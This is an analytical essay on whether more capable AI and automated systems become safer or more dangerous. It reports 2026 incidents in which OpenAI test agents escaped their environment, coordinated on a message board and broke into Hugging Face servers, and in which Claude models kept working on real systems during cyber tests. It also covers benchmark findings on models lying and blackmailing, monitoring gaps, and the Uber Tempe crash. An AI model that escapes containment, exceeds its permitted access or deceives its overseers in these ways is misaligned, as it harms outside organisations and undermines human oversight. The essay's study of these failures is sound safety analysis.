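The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products. The harm seems modest compared with what that access would have allowed, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

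Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13. Three days later it disclosed the attack and said it had notified law enforcement, but it still did not know who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on July 20, after an alert about agents' activity on its systems, and began shutting the test down. It told the public the next day. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the internal model, and it later paused some training of models meant for release. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

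### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connected.

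The models differed in how they behaved when they came across real systems. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes Claude Opus 4.7's case as the most serious. The model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

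Opus 4.7 and the internal model both had the capability to recognise a real system, but only one of them stopped, so something other than capability must explain the difference. Anthropic says it had removed the classifiers and monitoring that usually guard against misuse, but that the models were not the versions it sometimes tests without safety training.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23 and notified the organisations on July 27. PBS reports that two of them had not detected the activity and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Willison (2026), on his technology blog, called these incidents similar to OpenAI's but "less impressive". Wijk and colleagues say that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. They point to a report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that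 tests AI models.

### Were the tests to blame?

The main reply to this view is that people set up the tests badly and gave the agents too much access. Anthropic's incidents fit that description well. The models had been told that nothing around them was real, but nobody had disconnected them from the internet. If someone had, these runs would probably have harmed nobody.

OpenAI also made mistakes that had little to do with how capable its models were. It gave agents tasks that may have been impossible, and gave them no good way to stop. In late May, an internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI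 was not running its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests. It believes the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

The best evidence for the reply comes from a later experiment in which OpenAI gave agents the same kind of test but added the instructions and supporting software from its public products. In preliminary results, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. The additions presumably did not make the models less able to attack, so most of the danger in this case seems to have depended on how OpenAI was running them. Even after that reduction, some agents could still attack when a company runs tens of thousands of them, but they would have had far fewer partners to work with.

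People who blame capability answer that weaker models with the same access could not have done what these models did. This is very plausible for OpenAI's incident, because a model that couldn't discover new flaws would probably have stayed inside the test environment. Anthropic's environment was simply left open, but OpenAI had tested its own, and the agents got out by finding flaws that nobody had previously reported. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the affected system. It restarted its tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

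That sequence also suggests that a company can't solve the problem by correcting each mistake as it finds it. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Comparing the two models in the attack gives only weak evidence about whether more capable systems are more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about a tenth of the transcripts from agents that used or looked at the message board, but only about a twentieth of the attackers. That suggests its agents joined roughly half as often as those running on the internal model. However, OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, and it had trained the internal one to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The difference may therefore reflect the behavior that training encouraged more than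 the models' capabilities.

The claim about weaker models is less convincing for Anthropic's incidents. Internet access was already available, so a model did not have to break out of anything. Getting into a real database still takes some skill, but perhaps not much, given that two of the three organisations did not notice the intrusion.

A direct test would give older and newer models the same impossible tasks and the same amount of time in identical copies of the environment, then count how many attacked something outside it. Wijk and colleagues could not have run this test with the internal model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

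## The view that partly capable systems are the most dangerous

On a third view, danger rises and then falls as systems improve, whereas on the first two it moves in only one direction. A poor system is fairly safe under supervision because it fails so often that its supervisor stays alert, and an excellent system is safe because it hardly ever fails. The most dangerous systems are in between, because they work well enough that people stop watching them but still fail often enough to need supervision.

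This view applies only to systems that rely on a human supervisor. Waymo's driverless taxis have no one on board whose job is to take over, so their good safety record isn't evidence against this view.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. Those remaining tasks usually include taking over when something goes wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill.

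Physical skills decay without use. An operator who could once move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments may, after a long spell of only watching it, overshoot in both directions like a beginner. They also can't easily tell whether an odd response from the plant comes from a fault or from their own correction. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

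Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't reliably help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

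Bainbridge also saw a more serious problem in asking an operator to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person can't follow its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

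### What the experiments found

A meta-analysis published in 2014 tested part of this argument by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine does more of the job, for example when it diagnoses the situation, chooses what to do and does it, rather than only gathering information. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

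While the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance (+0.51). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34). More automation also tended to be associated with a poorer grasp of the situation (−0.29), although two of the 11 experiments that measured this found the opposite. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

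The pattern was strongest when the machine went beyond analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though that figure seems to come from only two of them. People who still make the decisions probably keep more of the knowledge they need to take over.

None of this proves that partly capable systems are the most dangerous. Rankings don't show how much worse people did, and the meta-analysis did not weigh rare bad failures against better routine performance. It also compared systems by how much they did, not by how often they failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed other research on the effect of rarer failures in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.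 The board concluded that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails, so a more reliable system makes its operator more likely to become complacent and miss a failure.

Some researchers doubt that such results carry over to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using experiments to predict performance in complex systems, which they think are fundamentally different from simple ones. Results from partly automated cars are also less consistent than the argument suggests. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed on both drivers' mental workload and how much they look away from the road.

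### How a peak can arise

Suppose that every failure the supervisor misses causes an accident. Then:

accidents per hour = (1 − share of failures the supervisor catches) ÷ hours between failures

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how a better system can cause more accidents.

| System | Hours between failures | Share of failures caught | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 hours |
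| Middling | 100 | 80% | 1 in 500 hours |
| Excellent | 10,000 | 20% | 1 in 12,500 hours |

The middling system fails a hundred times less often than the poor one but causes twice as many accidents, because its supervisor misses 20% of failures instead of 0.1%. That 200-fold increase outweighs the 100-fold drop in failures. Accidents must then fall between the middling system and the excellent one. The supervisor already misses a fifth of failures, so that share can grow at most fivefold, while failures become a hundred times rarer. If failures keep getting rarer, the accident rate must eventually fall even if the supervisor misses all of them.

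There is a peak only if supervisors' attention declines quickly enough. If the middling system's supervisor caught 90% of failures, the system would be exactly as safe as the poor one. At 99%, the system would have one accident in 10,000 hours, and there would be no peak.

The supervisor of the middling system is still very useful, since the system would have an accident every 100 hours without one. But an owner who looked only at the failure rate would see a hundredfold improvement and might reasonably wonder whether the supervisor could take on other work too.

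### The Tempe crash

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's self-driving division tested its cars with two people on board, one watching the road from the driver's seat and one taking notes on how the system behaved. Uber then fitted a tablet that made the note-taking simpler and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars.

About five months later, on the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), in Tempe. She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez (WNYC, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*), was alone in the car.

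According to the NTSB, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object, a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating a person walking across the road as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber's safety drivers often met such people and practised for them in training.

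The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that the car was going to hit Herzberg. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would make it brake violently. The car gave Vasquez no warning during that second. By the end of it, the car could not avoid Herzberg without exceeding Uber's braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and prepared to slow down gradually.

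Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that she spent about a third of her driving time looking down towards where she had put it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react.

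Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention does not explain Vasquez's distraction very well, because her longest look away from the road, which lasted 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes after she left the depot. Familiarity may explain more, because she had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB described her distraction as deliberate, but also as a typical effect of automation complacency.

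Volvo sold this model with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had them switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors and a driver who did nothing. In the simulations, the car's standard braking system avoided hitting her in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

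This simulation supports the view more directly than anything else in the case. An ordinary Volvo, with much less automation, would probably have done better that night even with an equally distracted driver. That does not show that ordinary Volvos were safer than Uber's test cars overall.

### Who took the blame

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. That November, prosecutors still had not decided whether to charge the driver, Vasquez, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

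The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this sort of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the human operator nearest to an accident takes the blame, despite having limited control over what the machine did, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

The metaphor fits Tempe only in part. Uber had removed the second person from the car, disabled the backup braking and rarely reviewed the video of its drivers, yet only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. But she had some control over the car, with a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, and Uber forbade her to use a phone. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers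 and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

A better complaint is that the criminal case dealt with one person's share of a failure that several people had made more likely. If a job typically makes people distracted, a company that depends on one person never being distracted should expect accidents. Uber caught 18 of its drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had evidence of the problem. Other legal processes can divide responsibility among several parties, as a jury did when it assigned Tesla part of the fault for an Autopilot crash.

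### Supervising AI agents

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's blog post, applies Bainbridge's observations to people who monitor AI agents doing office work. Her "impossible task" seems even harder here, because agents can produce work faster than anyone can read it. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026 that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible. He said companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems instead (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). One person would need nearly 200 hours to spend ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident, without looking at anything else the agents did.

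Painter's testimony suggests that people miss a lot, but danger would peak at partial capability only if they missed a growing share of agents' mistakes as agents improved. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve actions automatically, which looks like complacency, but they also interrupt it frequently, which does not. Neither habit shows what share of the agent's mistakes they caught. Someone who approves most actions automatically and steps in at the right moments may catch more than someone who clicks "yes" to every request out of habit.

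Noticing a failure also helps only if somebody acts on it. In the formula, the June alert counts as a failure the supervisors missed, because it did not lead OpenAI's staff to stop their test.

A safety driver in an autonomous car may have two seconds to react, while a person can often review an agent's work before anyone relies on it and can undo many of its mistakes afterwards. This helps less when the person has trouble judging the work. If an agent does in an afternoon what would take an expert several days, the expert may need a long time to check it properly, and a user who could not have done the task may be unable to check it at all.

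That could get worse with time. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants in the early 1980s relied on skills their operators had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. The same could happen to programmers who review a lot of code but write very little. They would catch fewer mistakes even if they were as careful as before.

### Can better design remove the peak?

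Many engineers would reply that the peak in danger comes from bad design. Attention monitoring and better handovers can raise the share of failures that people catch.

If a second supervisor also catches 80% of the middling system's failures, independently of the first, the two together miss only 4%. The accident rate falls from one in 500 hours to one in 2,500, which is lower than the poor system's rate, so the peak disappears. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two people in the same car can be distracted by the same conversation, or each assume the other is watching.

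Uber put a second person back in its cars when it resumed testing in December 2018. It also installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. It removed the one-second braking delay and changed the frequency of its own radars so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

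The NTSB said the second person and the cameras began to address the problems with oversight. It is hard to know how much they helped, because Uber had also cut its maximum testing speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined its cars to a one-mile loop. A camera can show only where a driver is looking, and a driver could look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

Handover problems are harder to fix when there is little time. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, report that when an autonomous system needs a person to take control, the person often doesn't have enough time to react. Bainbridge argued that where a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that if engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system.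 For slower failures, she suggested simulator practice or having operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift.

Designers can also leave some decisions with the person throughout, so that there is less to hand over. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets while pilots kept the final decision to release a weapon. The pilots responded faster in a monitoring task than they did under full automation. That fits the meta-analysis, in which people coped worst with breakdowns after the machine had been choosing the actions. An AI agent could similarly stop and ask its user to choose between plans, but a company that runs thousands of agents would soon have too few people to answer them.

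With that many agents, attention monitoring mostly means having AI systems watch other AI systems. OpenAI thinks its current monitoring would have given a day's warning before the Hugging Face break-in. That is far more warning than any driver gets, but it would have helped only if the security team had acted on it.

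## Whether failures become rarer faster than they become more harmful

The three views differ on how fast each term in the expected-harm formula changes. Suppose the developer of the system in the earlier example, which had an expected loss of $50,000 a year, releases a version that fails a tenth as often.

| System | Tasks a year | Failure rate | Average loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
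| Old version | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $50,000 |
| New version, same work | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| New version, higher stakes | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| New version, more work | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | $500 | $50,000 |
| New version, both | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |

When an upgrade makes failures per task ten times rarer, a tenfold rise in either the harm per failure or the number of tasks brings the yearly loss back to its old level. If both rise tenfold, the yearly loss is ten times what it was before the upgrade. The owner may still be pleased because the system does ten times as much work, but people who bear the losses without getting the benefits may not be.

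People who think capability makes systems safer expect the failure rate to fall faster than the other terms rise, and people who think it makes them more dangerous expect the reverse. On the third view, the rate that matters is the rate of failures no supervisor catches, which may fall by much less than tenfold.

### Half the time and four times in five

METR's time horizons give some idea of how the failure rate is changing for AI agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's original estimates for that model. At a 50% success rate, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded. At 80% it was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. So the model had improved a lot for users who needed it to succeed half the time, but hardly at all for those who needed it to succeed 80% of the time.

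METR fits a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that k is about 0.58. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. This estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the two figures, and a few odd failures on very short tasks could change it a lot. But a 50% horizon is clearly little help in judging a system for a job in which one failure in a hundred is too many.

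These estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) adopted a larger set, its 50% estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

Over a longer period, the 80% horizon on the newer set of tasks rose roughly a hundredfold, from 37 seconds for GPT-4 (March 2023) to about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which makes little difference here. This supports the optimists, as long as people keep giving agents the same tasks. If they give each new agent the longest tasks it can just about manage, the failure rate they see may hardly fall.

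### Succeeding every time

An agent that completes half its tasks might always succeed at the same half, or its result on every task might be as unpredictable as a coin toss. The former is much easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference by giving 15 models each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, a task's consistency is:

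(2p − 1)²

This measure is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 when it succeeds three times out of five. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted 165 general research tasks (the GAIA benchmark) and 26 airline customer-service tasks (τ-bench).

Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with measures of how well an agent coped with technical faults and reworded instructions, and how accurately it judged its own chance of being right. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on customer service and barely at all on research, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be reliable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but current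 agents are far from perfect.

Expected harm on a single task was measured separately, as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the severity when it does. In customer service, recent models broke rules much less often, and each company's most capable models did best. Most violations were minor or moderate, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

This is probably the best evidence that language-model agents become safer as they improve. But it comes from one small set of tasks, and an AI model judged the violations. Every agent also worked on the same airline's bookings, so the design doesn't test pessimists' worry that more capable agents will be given more power. A real company might let a better agent handle larger refunds or give it access to the accounts.

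### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

Some failures disappear when the agent tries again, while others come back every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by having models answer each question at least 30 times. They used Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. They split the error into two parts:

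error = bias² + variance

If the right answer is A, a model that always answers C has only bias, while one whose answers vary between B, C and D has a lot of variance. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

That share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern also appeared between shorter and longer attempts at the same question, so it is not due only to hard questions taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent ones on the hardest, although the trend for hard questions was noisy.

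A rise in variance's share of a model's error does not mean that errors are becoming more common. If total error falls from 100 to 20 while variance falls from 30 to 12, variance's share doubles from 30% to 60%, even though both variance and the rest of the error have fallen.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be partly reassuring, because scattered errors are easier to correct. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduces variance in proportion to the number of attempts but leaves bias unchanged. However, averaging can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

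The conclusion depends on developers having trained the model towards the right goal. The researchers believe this was true of their tasks, but they worry that bias would come to dominate if the goal were wrong. The Hugging Face attack looks like such a case, since more than 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined in. An error that thousands of copies make together can also do far more harm than the same number of unrelated errors.

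### Does good conduct improve with capability?

"Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. To test how easily this could happen, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, combining 12 benchmarks with weights chosen to best separate the models. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety benchmarks.

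More capable models did better on benchmarks that tested knowledge, such as which considerations are ethically relevant, but worse on some that tested how they tended to behave.

Two later studies looked more closely at conduct. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave models a reason to say something false, and separately asked them about the same fact without pressure. They counted a lie only when the two answers conflicted, so a model that was merely wrong did not count as dishonest. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information.

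A positive number in this table means that more capable models behaved more safely. The MASK figure measures capability by training compute, and the last two rows measure it by a pair of knowledge tests.

| What the test rewards | Models | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising ethical considerations (ETHICS) | 26 | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 26 | +0.81 |
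| Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | 26 | −0.50 |
| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | 26 | −0.67 |
| Not lying under pressure (MASK) | 27 | −0.60 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 21 | −0.44 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks, larger set | 40 | −0.16 |

The last two rows are a reason not to read too much into the negative numbers. When Wang and colleagues added 19 models, the correlation moved most of the way to zero, and they can't tell whether the relationship changed or the first result was partly chance. They also found that models with similar knowledge scores behaved differently depending on the developer. Among models from the same developer, capability and avoiding blackmail were almost unrelated on average.

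Other recent results are mostly consistent with this. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests ten leading models as agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62% of cases on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had 12 models run competing vending businesses and found no correlation between a model's capability and how often its messages were misaligned. The same seems to hold for milder misconduct. *No More, No Less* (2026) placed useful hints and irrelevant instructions where agents would encounter them, and GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent but comparatively poor at following only the hints.

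A model's behavior therefore seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on how capable it is. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than general improvement alone would predict. This is evidence against the claim that more capable models automatically behave well, but it doesn't show that capability makes them behave worse. These scenarios are also artificial, and the models may have recognized that they were being tested, which could have affected the results.

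Even if capability leaves the rate of misconduct unchanged, it can still make each incident more harmful.

### When a rarer failure is worse

Anthropic has described Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model (the one most inclined to do what its developers intend) and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true if the harm from each failure grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. The description is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and nobody has measured either factor well enough to check it.

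The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in a UK AI Security Institute simulation, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task, unasked, through software they relied on. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off, so these percentages don't predict how often customers would see such attacks.

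On this test the more capable model did worse by a factor of nearly five. Only successful attacks count as complete, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried less often, or it may have tried just as often and failed more often. Which of these happened hardly matters for estimating harm from these two models, but it is essential for knowing whether greater capability made the model more likely to attempt attacks or only more likely to succeed at them.

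### Could safety measures make things worse?

If severity grows with capability, delaying a failure may make it worse. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne base an argument against safety measures on this point in *AI Safety* (2024). They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now.

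The version about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

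Together these premises imply that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise they reject. They don't extend the argument to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

Optimists reject the first premise, which dates back at least to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). That paper claimed that safety measures would at best delay the full outbreak of problems. A small yearly risk does make failure nearly certain eventually if it never changes. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure stays below 20%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly, because it relies on fallible people and devices and gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas doing damage takes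 no precision. Even if safety kept pace on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous once systems were powerful enough.

Others accept that a failure will happen but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. The philosophers reply that nets have the same weaknesses as other safety measures, and that some harm can't be undone. They concede that some measures both prevent and limit failures. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher and also let her slow her fall, so falling from higher up might no longer be worse. Restricting an AI agent's permissions seems to be a similar measure, because it blocks some failures entirely and makes others smaller.

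A third reply is that the argument covers only the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it means the first attack kills 15 times as many people, but 2,000 fewer people die overall. Cappelen and colleagues agree that we should save the village. They think AI is less clear-cut, because an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, and because AI that seems safe may attract money that speeds up the development of dangerous AI.

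A safety measure can make the first failure more expensive on average while reducing the total expected loss. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of failing each year, and a failure costs $1 million in the first year and 5% more each year after that. The first failure then costs $1.25 million on average. Halving the yearly risk raises that average to about $1.8 million, as the argument predicts. But if the system stays in use after each failure, halving the risk also halves the expected loss over ten years, from about $2.5 million to $1.3 million.

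The argument is therefore strongest for a failure so bad that nothing comes after it. It is much weaker for the accidents recorded so far, because people kept using autonomous systems afterward and could learn from what had happened.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Researchers would need to measure each term of the formula separately, over several generations of the same system. For the failure rate, they could give successive models identical tasks and permissions and count harmful actions per task. Counting attempts as well as successes would show whether a difference like the one between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol came from conduct or skill. If supervisors normally review the work, researchers would also need to count the failures that supervisors miss.

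Tests can't show how many tasks people will hand over to a better system or how much harm each failure will cause, because both depend on how people use it. Developers and deployers could record both, along with the access they grant the system.

Severity would be the hardest to estimate because one rare event can dominate the average. If 999 failures cost $1,000 each, the average is $1,000, but one more failure that costs $10 million raises it to about $11,000. A company that had not yet had the $10 million failure would underestimate its expected loss per failure by a factor of about 11. Near misses would help correct this estimate if companies recorded both what an agent did and what its access would have let it do, which would be very different for the Hugging Face attack.

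## How much operating experience proves a system safe

A record without deaths is strong evidence of safety only if it is long enough that a dangerous system would probably have caused one. Suppose a company's driverless cars have covered 100 million miles without a death. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cover that distance without a death about a third of the time, by luck.

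### The zero-failure rule

Let λ be the number of failures per mile and n the number of miles driven. If failures happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of having none is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

To be confident that the true rate is below λ, we need a distance that a system with rate λ would rarely complete without a failure. If C is the confidence we want, that chance should be only 1 − C:

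e^(−λn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

For 95% confidence, the system must go about three times the average distance between failures without failing, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.0. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

"95% confidence" means that a fleet no safer than people would pass this test only one time in 20. A fleet that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being safer than people, because that chance also depends on what we knew about the fleet beforehand.

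A fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would still have a 45% chance of failing the test by having at least one death in 275 million miles.

### The RAND study

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, applied this rule to driverless cars. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles required to test the death rate. Reported injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same test would take 3.9 million miles (two months) for injuries and 1.6 million (one month) for crashes.

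A real fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles of driving researchers would need to estimate a death rate that isn't zero. To estimate it to within 20% with 95% confidence, they need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the test fleet. The number of deaths needed is the same however safe the cars are, so cars that were ten times safer would have to drive ten times as far for an equally precise estimate.

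If autonomous cars had a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test over 5 billion miles would have an even chance of showing that they were safer. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could demonstrate safety by test driving alone before selling its cars.

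The distances RAND calculated still hold for the death rate it assumed, but its hypothetical fleet now looks small. Waymo added about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, more than RAND's fleet would cover in two years. However, Waymo did so by running a taxi service, so the public shared the road with its cars while the evidence accumulated.

### Why parity is the hardest point to test

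Suppose a system's failure rate is a fraction δ lower than the human benchmark λ. Over n miles, human drivers would have λn failures on average, and the system would have (1 − δ)λn. Both counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation roughly equal to the square root of the average. A test can tell them apart only if the gap between the averages, δλn, is large compared with this variation:

δλn ≥ z_α√(λn) + z_β√((1 − δ)λn)

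Here z_α sets how rarely the test may pass a system that is no better than people (1.645 for 5% of the time), and z_β sets how often it should recognise one that really is better (0.842 for 80% of the time). Solving for n gives:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β√(1 − δ))² ÷ (δ²λ)

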